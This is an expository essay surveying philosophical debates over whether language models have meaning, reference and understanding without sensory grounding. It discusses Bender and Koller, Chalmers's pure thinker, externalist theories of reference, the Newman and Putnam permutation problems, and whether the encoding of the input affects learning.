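The argument became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others. Much of the paper concerns the environmental impact of large language models and the biases in their data. It also describes a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper takes its theory of meaning from Bender and Koller and does not argue for it again, so many people who repeat the phrase have never seen the premises it rests on.

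In *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay of "frequently unasked questions", Bender (2026) returned to the title phrase a little over five years after she and her co-authors coined it. By then people were applying it to many things. She had followed its use on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in how new expressions develop. One of her co-authors, Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell who co-wrote the review on understanding), has since distinguished language models from "AI systems", which she says the phrase does not describe. Mitchell also defends the phrase as a remedy for treating machines as people.

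Bender and Koller's 2020 version of the thesis holds that we can know a priori, meaning without observation, that form never teaches meaning. If so, no test score counts against the thesis, because success shows only that a system can do the task without meaning or that its data contained more than form. The thesis is therefore safe from refutation but nearly useless for predicting what models will do. The part of their argument that did make a prediction, the claim about "Three plus five equals", was wrong.

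The strongest reply to the parrot argument concerns its scope. Gyges argues that if the claim covers only systems trained only to predict strings, which is how the 2021 paper defines language models, it does not apply to the leading models since GPT-4, which have also learned from images. If the claim covers those models too, it fails by Bender and Koller's own standard, because the models have the kind of data that was supposed to be missing. Gyges also counts reinforcement learning as grounding. If a learner can get some of Java's meaning from passing unit tests in its training data, then a model that writes its own programs and is scored on whether they run should learn more. This point is more interesting here because it also applies to text-only models.

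Gyges overstates the result. He writes that no observation could falsify the argument, because it follows from definitions, and also that the evidence has falsified it "in every possible way". These can't both be true of the same claim. The evidence has falsified the argument's predictions about ability, but not its definitional thesis. A test suite score also doesn't connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. By the standard Gyges borrows, a model has learned as much meaning as its data represent, and running code represents a lot about Java but very little about coconuts.

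*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) takes an intermediate position. Moore rejects the idea that meaning is separate from how people use words, and accepts that enough data could in principle produce a system whose messages nobody could tell from a person's. He objects that text *under-specifies* what people mean, because it leaves out much of what they perceive and share. He expected even a model trained on text and still pictures to do poorly if shown a tower of blocks and asked whether it would fall without the block a finger points to. He therefore asks how many parameters, how much data and how many kinds of data a model needs to come close to human understanding. His position is the inefficiency claim from the previous section, with some doubt about whether the necessary resources are attainable.

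## The argument that thinking and referring require senses

Even if a text-only model can learn which sentences follow from which, something still has to connect its words to the things they are about. Many critics of language models think only the senses can do this. Long before computers, Aquinas held that everything in the intellect comes through the senses, and Hume traced all simple ideas to sense impressions. Plato and Descartes disagreed because they thought the intellect could work without a body.

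### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument in order to reject it. It runs as follows:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as a sense. When a person sees something, information comes in from outside, the person has an experience, and the brain forms a picture-like representation. Chalmers counts a capacity as a sense if it has any one of these three features. By that definition, reading typed text is a sense and premise 1 is false. This does little to answer people who make the argument, since they mean senses such as sight and touch. The broad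 definition also makes premise 2 harder to refute, because a thinker without senses must lack all three features. Chalmers spends most of his effort on that premise.

The general claim, which he calls the *sense-thought thesis*, is that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The words "having had" allow for someone who loses their senses and goes on thinking. The thesis can be limited to humans or cover every possible thinker, and only the wider version applies to AI. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but thought angels could think without senses. Experiments on how people think are therefore only indirect evidence about premise 2.

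### The pure thinker

A single possible thinker without senses would refute the claim that all thinking requires them. Chalmers proposes a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has no mental imagery and has never had any senses. He traces the idea to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they did not touch. Avicenna thought that the man would still be sure of his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers knows of no real pure thinker. Helen Keller was deaf and blind, but she could touch, smell and taste, and she lost her sight and hearing after birth. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think.

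Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system that has no inputs and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems conceivable. He adds the principle that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a *defeater*, a fact that shows the case is either not really conceivable or conceivable but impossible. If there is no defeater, pure thinkers are possible and premise 2 is false.

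The most serious challenge to the claim that the imaginary system thinks would be a hidden essence of thinking. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition is not water. Scientists might similarly discover that all real thinking involves some state that requires senses. The system would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a system that meets every ordinary criterion for thinking is thinking, and that even if it were only schminking, it would be on a par with people who think.

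He then considers five theories that might supply such an essence. Each has a weak version about *some* thoughts and a strong version about *all* thoughts, and only a strong version would rule out a pure thinker.

| Theory | What thoughts partly consist of | Chalmers's reason for doubting the strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation | This is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and research on people's mathematical concepts favours representations that belong to no particular sense |
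| Externalism | Relations to the environment | "Water" may require them, but a thinker who borrows no words from others could still judge that two plus two is four |
| Extended mind | Active use of tools outside the head | The usual argument for the theory assumes that some thinking happens without tools |
| Embodied mind | Processes in the body | Recent reviews find the weak version much more plausible |
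| Enactive mind | Movement | Arithmetic may require mental acts, but hardly the ability to move |

If even some thoughts require senses, as the weak versions hold, text leaves a gap that more text won't fill, which is enough to support the ceiling claim. Chalmers's argument therefore threatens the no-understanding claim but not the ceiling claim, and he accepts that there are things a mind without senses could not fully grasp.

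### From conceivable to possible

People can conceive of things that are impossible. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. We can imagine that someone proves it tomorrow, or that a computer finds an exception, but one of these is impossible and nobody knows which. Chalmers can say that one of them has a defeater we have yet to discover, but then the pure thinker might have one too. He admits this and calls his quick arguments "far from conclusive".

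It is also unclear what we are imagining when we imagine a pure thinker. We can easily imagine a machine whose states follow one another like the steps of a proof, but it's harder to say what makes one of those states a judgment about the number two. If its role in the machine's reasoning is enough, we have imagined a thinker. But if the state also needs some link to things that somebody has counted, we have imagined only a machine running through steps, much like Searle in his room. Someone who accepts the sensory theory of meaning will think the link is needed, so the thought experiment gives them little reason to change their mind.

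The thought experiment shows how strong premise 2 is. Its defenders have to explain why nobody could think about prime numbers without eyes, ears or skin, and the example of "red" does not help them do that. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses is not, by itself, a reason to say that language models cannot think. The possibility of a pure thinker does not show that training a network on text would produce one, and he does not claim that it does.

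### What Mary lacks

A pure thinker could have the concepts of logic, mathematics, cause, part and self. It could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, or that some law relates three quantities. But it could not think about Barack Obama or water, since these thoughts seem to require some connection to the man or the liquid. It also could not single out an object in front of it and think "that".

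Language models receive text, so Chalmers compares them to a *pure thinker/talker*, a being that understands and produces language but has no other contact with the world. Language still lets this being think about particular people. It can read that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, and then think about Obama, as most people who have never met him do. If someone points at a person and types "That person is hungry", it can rely on the speaker's pointing to think about that person too.

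A thinker/talker would still not fully grasp red, pain or loudness. Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour there. Many people think she learns what red looks like only when she leaves and first sees something red. Before that she used the word correctly and knew more about red than almost anyone, but her understanding was incomplete. Chalmers thinks a thinker/talker would be in the same position with colours, sounds and skills such as riding a bicycle. He is less sure about space. Such a being could learn the mathematics of space, but might lack the part of the concept that comes from seeing things laid out around one.

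Comparing language models to Mary overstates what they have to work with, because Mary, unlike a text-only model, can see shapes and shades of grey and walk around her room.

Chalmers doubts that an ideal Mary, who can draw every conclusion from what she knows, could answer any new question after leaving the room, although she might answer some faster. An ordinary Mary might well do better once she could see colours, because she could not work through all the optics and neuroscience in her head. Real AI systems aren't ideal reasoners either, so a lack of experience could make them less accurate on some questions, even if the answers follow from what they have read. That would support the inefficiency claim.

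In *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for a debate in March 2023, Chalmers (2023) gave short answers to four questions. He answered that language models do not need senses for thought in general, arguably need them for some kinds of thought, and do not need them to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. On whether current models understand, he answered "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He suggested separating behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands, and expected that beyond a certain point the rest would be a dispute about words.

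### How a name reaches its bearer

A thinker/talker can think about Obama only if a name can connect it to someone it has never met. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that names and many other words work this way. Their view, called *externalism* about reference, holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to language models. They begin with an example in which ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail shaped like the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

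Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read that one false sentence about him. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. But the message is false and about Peano, so the name must refer to him in some other way. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody names a person, others pick up the name, and each new speaker joins a chain that leads back to the person named, as Luke did by reading a sentence.

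Putnam made a similar point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Even before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, an Earth speaker's "water" refers to H₂O and a Twin Earth speaker's refers to XYZ, although the liquids look and taste the same and the speakers believe the same things about them. The reference differs because their communities have been talking about different liquids. Speakers also rely on experts, so someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

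Bender and Koller argued that a model can't work out from form alone what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that speakers can refer without working this out. Luke couldn't have worked out who "Peano" refers to, but when he uses the name, it still refers to Peano. The text that a model learns from was written by people who used its words to refer, so the words already have a history of referring when they reach the model. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to use the screen and typed "Get me out of here!", most people would treat him as a speaker of the language.

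This reply works only if a language model belongs to a linguistic community, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen give no decisive argument that it does. They consider two possible requirements for membership. Members may have to draw ordinary inferences, for instance from "elm" to "tree", and a model should be able to learn these from text. Members may also have to intend to use words as their community does. That intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without any theory of communities or reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have even such a slight intention.

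### The aardvark and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They accept externalism but point out that Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, it refers to the aardvark when they use it, even though they learned it from people talking about the emperor.

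Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that intentions settle what ambiguous words mean. Sita sees a shape in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The shape is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the baseball bat, but most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore decides the meaning, even though her listeners interpret her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require very little of an intention. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains why she spoke.

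They deny that a language model has anything comparable, because it encodes the letters "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the vector is the same only where text enters the network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that the model then builds representations that depend on context, so "bat" next to "cave" and "bat" next to "innings" get different vectors. A model may therefore have internal states that separate the two meanings and affect what it writes next. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside networks.

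Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give an argument that does not depend on vectors. Suppose that a community speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* texts would have the same numbers in its network as one trained on English, and would give the same answers. They conclude that what the model writes is not sensitive to meaning. But the same is true of people if externalism is true. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth say the same things about "water" but refer to different liquids. Chalmers expects the same of two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on each planet. The English* case is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks that a difference in reference requires a difference inside the speaker.

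Some philosophers avoid the question of intentions by arguing that a model's output gets its meaning from people. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy keeps the book's meaning because the copier reproduces the text, while a language model writes new sentences. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names in a model's output refer through the chains of use that Kripke described, which reach back to the people who wrote its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this account but still allows that the output can be true or false, with a reference derived from the purposes of the system's designers.

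If Koch or Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring is very easy. Luke refers to Peano even though his only true beliefs about him are trivial, such as that people call him "Peano". So if a model can refer, that would undercut one argument against it, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model knows or can do anything else.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for something inside the network that is about the world, not just a chain of use. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it represents. The others are sensorimotor grounding (links to perception and action), relational grounding (links to other representations), communicative grounding (a shared understanding between speakers) and epistemic grounding (links to a body of knowledge). They argue that Harnad's problem is about referential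 grounding and that a lack of sensorimotor grounding does not settle it.

In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they summarise two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept that state *because* it carries that information. The first condition is not enough on its own. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but that is not why the tree has them.

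Text meets the information condition because people write about what they see and do. The selection condition is harder to meet, since next-token prediction rewards predicting the next token whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If that training rewards accurate answers, it preserves internal states because they carry correct information about uranium or elections. They think, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where keeping track of the position is a good way to predict the next legal move.

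On this account, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. A model that learns from pictures may represent only patterns of pixels. A language model that sends commands to a robot's separate controller gains no grounding from the robot's movements. That would change if the robot's successes and failures shaped the model, as they do in recent systems that learn from images, instructions and movements together. So Coelho Mollo and Millière think that how a system learns matters more than the medium it learns from.

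Their case depends on what the training rewards. Human raters score answers by how accurate and helpful they seem, and if raters like a confident mistake, training will favour the states that produce it. The case is stronger where the score depends on the facts, as when a program checks the answer to a sum.

One reader of the blog post objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a set temperature, until their internal states guide them to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that those states have a little meaning too, because they say that a system can have grounded states without having a mind or understanding anything. This raises the question, also asked in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), of what referential grounding is worth if it is no evidence of understanding. It matters to those who think that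 meaning is impossible without it, but we can't use it to predict what the system will get right.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière have only added another description to their list, and that a description of grounding does not ground anything. The second point is true, but it does not count against their view, because a description can be accurate without doing what it describes.

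### Meaning as conceptual role

Words may not get their meaning from reference. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends the view that a concept's meaning comes from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning although both refer to Venus, and "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that critics can't use a model's architecture, training data or training objective to establish that it lacks meaning, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. As van Duijn and colleagues note, the view is most attractive for words such as "justice", "prime number" and "quark", since nobody learned these by looking at examples.

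Conceptual roles and reference are compatible. Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker's concepts would get their content from their roles in its reasoning, and that its thoughts would still be true or false of the world. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts 16 possible positions in this debate, which differ on whether plain language models have meaning or only chatbots trained on feedback do, whether that meaning is inferential or referential, and whether reference has internal or external causes. He finds that people have defended only five of them.

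Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the conceptual-role view on "and", which should be an easy case. The usual rules let one infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer either part from the whole. They argue that a language model could always follow these rules without meaning "and". They compare it to an AND gate, an electrical component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. The gate has the same structure as the rules, but nobody thinks that it means "and". The rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false.

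The wiring of a logic gate doesn't determine which logical function it computes. An AND gate, for example, outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If high means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or".

### Eight ways to label a compass

The gate is an instance of a general problem. Suppose that a learner knows four words, "north", "east", "south" and "west", and has data only on which directions are next to each other. North is next to east, east to south, south to west, and west to north. The learner has to match the words to the real directions. It can match "north" to any of the four, and "east" to either of the two directions next to that one, which settles "south" and "west". So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible matchings fit the data perfectly, and the learner cannot use the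 data to distinguish north from east.

More sentences narrow down what the direction words can mean. Suppose the learner already knows what the sun is and what rising is. "The sun rises in the east" then identifies east, and therefore west, but north and south could still be swapped. "At noon in London the sun is in the south" rules out that swap.

But the learner may not know what "sun" and "rises" refer to either. In the sentence "The sun rises in the east and sets in the west", we can exchange "east" with "west" and "rises" with "sets" and get another true sentence that says the same thing. Adding that the sun rises in the morning and sets in the evening does not rule out this exchange, because we can exchange "morning" and "evening" too. The exchange fails when the text mentions that people eat breakfast in the morning and that breakfast often includes eggs, because no evening counterpart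 fits all the same sentences. Ordinary text contains many such asymmetries. For example, more people live north of the equator than south of it, and polar bears live at only one of the poles. In a large body of text, there is probably no way to exchange words that preserves all these facts.

This answers the problem of the eight labels, because it gives "north" a position that no other word shares, but it does not fully answer an older objection from the mathematician Max Newman. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that through science we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge. Suppose the names of any four things, such as a spoon, a shoe, Paris and the Moon, are written in a circle, and two things count as "neighbours" if their names are next to each other. The four things then have the structure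 of the compass. If any relation counts, knowing the structure of a set of things amounts to knowing only how many there are.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* notes that the objection is less damaging if Russell is instead read as saying that we know how actual objects are related but not which objects they are. That is still substantial knowledge, close to what Chalmers expects of a pure thinker.

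Putnam later used a similar idea against theories of reference. We could pair Paris with the Moon, and every other object in the world with something else. If "Paris" now names the Moon, and "is a city" applies to whatever is paired with a city, then "Paris is a city" is still true. If we reinterpret every other name and description in the same way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Adding more sentences cannot rule out this interpretation, because we can reinterpret them too, including sentences about eggs and polar bears.

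So lopsided facts solve the compass problem only if words such as "rises" and "lives" stand for ordinary relations rather than contrived ones. Philosophers have two main ways to rule out the contrived ones. One is to say that some relations are more natural than others, and that words stand for the natural ones where they can. The other is to say that causes fix reference, so "Paris" names Paris because that city, not the Moon, led people to use the word as they do. Putnam objected that "cause" is also a word, which we can reinterpret like the rest. The usual reply is that causation itself, rather than any statement about it, fixes reference.

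Both answers can also apply to a text-only model. Its use of "Paris" traces back to the city too, though through many writers. Seeing Paris would not avoid Putnam's problem unless we already accept that a causal link can fix what an experience is about. The objection therefore raises a puzzle about how anything refers, for people as well as machines. Twin Earth is an extreme case, since its inhabitants could not tell by reading, looking or tasting whether they were drinking H₂O or XYZ.

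One remaining practical difference is that a text-only model can't point north, as a person standing in a field can, although it can still help someone else to do so. If a user types that the sun is rising on their left, the model can work out that they are facing south. But the model has no sense of "here" or "that way", and Chalmers had already listed such thoughts among those that a thinker can get from language only secondhand.

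The compass example also suggests a way to test a proposal by Anders Søgaard, which Eichholtz (2023) discusses in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. Søgaard proposes grounding a language model by matching its vectors for words to a vision model's vectors for objects. There is evidence that the two sets of vectors can have nearly the same geometric shape. If that shape is asymmetric enough, one could match the sets without being told which word goes with which picture. If it is as symmetric as a compass, several matches will fit equally well, and the method can't determine which is correct.

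### The case for senses and action

Harnad has not changed his mind since 1990. In a recent commentary, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he accepts that language models can hold a conversation as well as a person, but regards their method as cheating. Alan Turing's test was supposed to show how a mind might produce conversation. A model passes it by finding patterns in almost everything people have written, which Harnad compares to using superhuman crib notes. He would set a harder test, in which a robot must also deal with the things it talks about as well as a person does.

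A learner grounds its first words by acting on things, finding out whether it acted correctly, and gradually picking out the features that separate, say, edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Studies of dictionaries suggest that a learner who has grounded as few as a thousand words this way could learn the rest from definitions. In his view, a language model has not grounded even one such set of words. It can still teach a grounded learner through definitions, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in them.

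Harnad argues that a learner must act and receive correction as well as sense. His requirement concerns how a system learns as much as what it receives, so a model that had only been shown a billion photographs would not meet it.

But Harnad mostly asserts that sensorimotor learning is the only source of grounding, and he does not explain why the causal chains that let Luke refer to Peano cannot do the same for a model. He would probably answer that Luke had a stock of grounded words before he read about Peano. That is true, and Izzy had no such stock, so people who think that Izzy's words refer will reject Harnad's requirement. Someone who shares Harnad's interest in what a learner can *do* with mushrooms has less reason to care whether Izzy refers to them. Since Harnad concedes that ungrounded models can talk like people, his theory gives no reason to expect them to fail at text-only tasks.

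Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that direct contact has no special value once somebody has the knowledge. A fact that one person learned by looking can serve another person equally well as evidence, and most of what anyone knows about history or physics is secondhand. This argument is persuasive for facts that people have written down, but it doesn't cover what nobody has managed to put into words. It also assumes that a model can have knowledge, which Harnad denies.

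Chalmers quotes a broader claim by the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, that word meaning in people and in AI systems "must be grounded in perception and action". If the meaning of "cup" includes whatever lets a person pick up the right object when asked for a cup, they are right, almost by definition, about any system that can only read and write. Their claim is much harder to defend for "two" or "therefore". The weak version, that many everyday words need this grounding, is plausible, but the strong version, that all words need it, faces the same difficulty as premise 2.

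Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT is not. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, report that Stoljar and Zhang attribute ChatGPT's irrationality partly to a lack of grounding. Their argument differs from the one Chalmers rejects, since a being could lack senses and still be rational, as his arithmetician seems to be. It therefore depends on showing that language models in particular are irrational, and on how irrational a being can be and still think, since people are often irrational too.

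Ma and Narayanan take a middle position. They define an intelligent agent as one that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction requires no grounding, as language models prove, but that the other three do, because an agent must tell good outcomes from bad ones and see what its actions change. The environment that supplies this feedback can be digital. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money, with a human helper who only carries out its instructions. The model would learn from its successes and failures without a body.

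They show that having all four abilities would be enough for intelligence under five well-known definitions, but not that an intelligent agent must have all four. To fill this gap, they add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the definitions, but an agent might satisfy one with some other combination of abilities. They also leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. They define a symbol as grounded if it has a consistent, causal connection to something outside the symbols, and the symbols of a text-only model that learns from the results of programs it runs might meet that definition.

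They concede that a system could in principle learn how physical objects behave without a body, but they think it would learn so inefficiently that a body "may be the only tractable way".

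## Why the encoding of the input may not matter, and where its content does

People who think that understanding requires senses treat seeing a thing and reading about it as very different ways of learning. Inside a computer, the difference is harder to find. A photograph reaches a neural network as numbers that give the colour of each dot, and a sentence reaches it as numbers that stand for tokens. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore argue that the medium makes no difference in itself:

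1. Every digital input, whatever it came from, is a string of numbers.
2. A reversible change of encoding loses no information.
3. What a learner can learn in principle depends on the information it receives.
4. Therefore it makes no difference in principle whether a learner receives given information as text or as images.

### A circle in 64 digits

Draw a circle on a grid of eight rows and eight columns by blackening the squares it passes through. Write 1 for a black square and 0 for a white one:

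```
00111100
01000010
10000001
10000001
10000001
10000001
01000010
00111100
```

Now write the rows one after another on a single line:

```
0011110001000010100000011000000110000001100000010100001000111100
```

The line still contains the whole picture. If the rows, columns and digits are all numbered from 0, the square in row r and column c becomes digit 8r + c. Dividing a digit's position by 8 gives the row as the whole part and the column as the remainder. For example, digit 16 is a 1, and 16 = 8 × 2 + 0, so the square in row 2, column 0 is black. Applying this rule to all 64 digits reproduces the original drawing exactly.

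A program can work out that the picture shows a circle without ever displaying it. The centre of the grid is at row 3.5, column 3.5. By Pythagoras's theorem, each of the 20 black squares is either 3.54 or 3.81 squares from that point. These distances are nearly equal, and all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. A colour photograph can also be written as text, and one that is a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high takes three million numbers.

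The second premise is a theorem of information theory. If I(X; Y) measures how much an input X tells us about some fact Y, and f is a reversible change of encoding, then I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y). People who make this argument conclude that receiving input as text need not be a disadvantage. Searle used much the same point to argue that a camera would not help the man in his room understand Chinese.

However, the argument applies only to the same information in two formats. A reader can redraw the circle from the 64 digits, but not from the sentence "I drew a small circle", because many drawings fit it. Most text that people write leaves out detail in the same way. The argument therefore shows that text could carry everything a camera records, but not how much of it existing text does carry.

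### Chalmers's claim and the puzzle it leaves

Chalmers applies the argument to trained models. Suppose developers write out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and give it to a text-only model. He expects the two models to do about equally well on questions in words, provided they are powerful enough and similar in design and size. He thinks translating between the formats would be almost trivial for a powerful model.

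He reaches this view by reasoning, without an experiment that keeps the information the same while changing the medium. As evidence, he cites two versions of GPT-4, one trained with images and one without. They usually scored about the same on tests such as law exams, and he suspects that the image version's small advantages came from facts that were in its pictures but not in its text. This is weak support, since such exams consist mostly of words.

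In 2020, OpenAI trained a network called Image GPT, with the same basic design as its language models, to predict the next pixel in pictures, each presented as one long sequence. The design included no information about which pixels were neighbours. A simple classifier that used the network's representations could then sort small photographs into ten classes with about 96% accuracy, so the network had learned a lot about what the pictures showed. But Image GPT needed far more computation than competing methods designed for images.

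Chalmers leaves one puzzle open. It seems natural to say that a multimodal model could have sensory representations, and perhaps even sensory experiences, that a text-only model cannot. But if both models process strings of numbers in much the same way, it is odd that so much should depend on whether a string came from an image file or from a text copy of that file. The puzzle is less pressing for people, whose brains process sights and sentences very differently. He lists three possible answers:

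- Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
- Text-only models can have them too, at least when they process images written out as text.
- Only multimodal models have them, because text and images play different roles in those systems.

He tentatively favours the answer that text-only models can have them too. A model would then have something like sight when it reads the 64 digits, but not when it reads a poem about the full moon. The last answer is also stronger than the puzzle suggests, because many existing models process the two inputs differently. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) explain in *Seeing Isn't Enough* that text goes straight into the language model, while an image first passes through a separate network that turns it into a form the language model can use.

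### Nerve impulses, vibrating chairs and ferrets

Brains seem to provide a precedent, since they learn from the brief electrical impulses that the eyes, ears and skin all send. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argues in *Do large language models understand us?* that suitable networks, biological or digital, can learn patterns from any available input. He cites Daniel Kish, a blind man who finds his way by clicking his tongue and listening to the echoes. Kish describes the result as a fuzzy three-dimensional geometry that becomes clear with each click.

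Sensory substitution devices convey information from one sense through another. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a television camera to a chair with 400 small vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the camera's picture on the sitter's skin. With practice, blind people learned to recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup. Those who moved the camera themselves began to perceive objects in front of them, while people who sat passively tended to feel only a pattern on their backs. Later devices use a grid of electrodes on the tongue, though Agüera y Arcas notes that they give only low resolution.

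Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted nerve fibres from the eye in newborn ferrets. They removed the fibres' normal targets and cut off the usual input to the part of the brain that relays sound. The fibres grew into this relay, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 the group reported that many cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

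They also tested whether the animals could see with this rewired cortex. They rewired one side of the brain in a few ferrets and taught them to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light that only the normal side could detect. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went mostly to the spout for light. But their sight on that side was less sharp than normal, and the cells that respond to different angles were arranged in a less orderly way than in the visual cortex. The cortex can therefore adapt to a different kind of input, but its original wiring still affects the result.

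These cases all support the claim that the route information takes matters little. But they don't show that a description can replace a picture, because the chair, the tongue device and the rerouted nerves all delivered signals that preserved the layout of the scene and changed when the learner moved. The brains receiving those signals also had structure that evolved for dealing with a three-dimensional world, which a new neural network lacks. And if people do learn more from a camera they control, how a system learns matters too.

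### The same information can be harder to learn from

A message in a good cipher is a reversible encoding of the original. Someone with unlimited time could try every key, but to any actual learner the message looks like noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this difference. The standard measures of information assume unlimited computing power, so they don't change when data is re-encoded or reordered. But these changes do affect real systems. Language models, for example, learn English better left to right than backwards.

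Finzi and colleagues therefore define *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Roughly, they consider only the models the learner can run, and find the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. They count only the part of the description that specifies the model, and treat the rest as noise. On this account, two encodings of the same facts can contain different amounts of learnable structure for the same learner. The third premise of the encoding argument is true "in principle" but can be badly wrong about what a system will learn in practice.

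Scrambled pictures are a simple example. Rearranging the dots of every picture in a collection in the same random way loses no information, because anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it. (If each picture were rearranged differently, undoing it would require a separate key for every picture.) *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports this experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A convolutional network, the design that LeCun pioneered in the late 1980s, recognised 99.5% of the ordinary digits. The same kind of network learned more slowly on the scrambled digits and never did as well.

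The reason is that a convolutional network looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, such as a short edge or a corner. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that this works because neighbouring dots in natural images are related, and a scramble sends neighbours to opposite ends of the picture. A plain network, in which every dot has its own connections, has no such expectation. If x is the picture, P the scramble and W the network's first set of connections, then

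Wx = (WP⁻¹)(Px).

The network can therefore do the same calculation on the scrambled picture by rearranging its connections in the same way. Since training starts from random connections, the rearranged set is no harder to find. In the MNIST experiment, the plain network did better than the convolutional one on scrambled digits throughout training.

The kind of scramble also matters. *Can Encrypted Images Still Train Neural Networks?* (2024) describes one that swirls small photographs but keeps most neighbouring dots together. Networks trained on the swirled photographs still reached 87.56% to 92.04% accuracy, while a random rearrangement reduced accuracy severely. How hard an encoding is therefore depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. People have such a bias too. They see the circle at once in the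 grid of digits but hardly at all in the single line, where squares that touched vertically are eight places apart.

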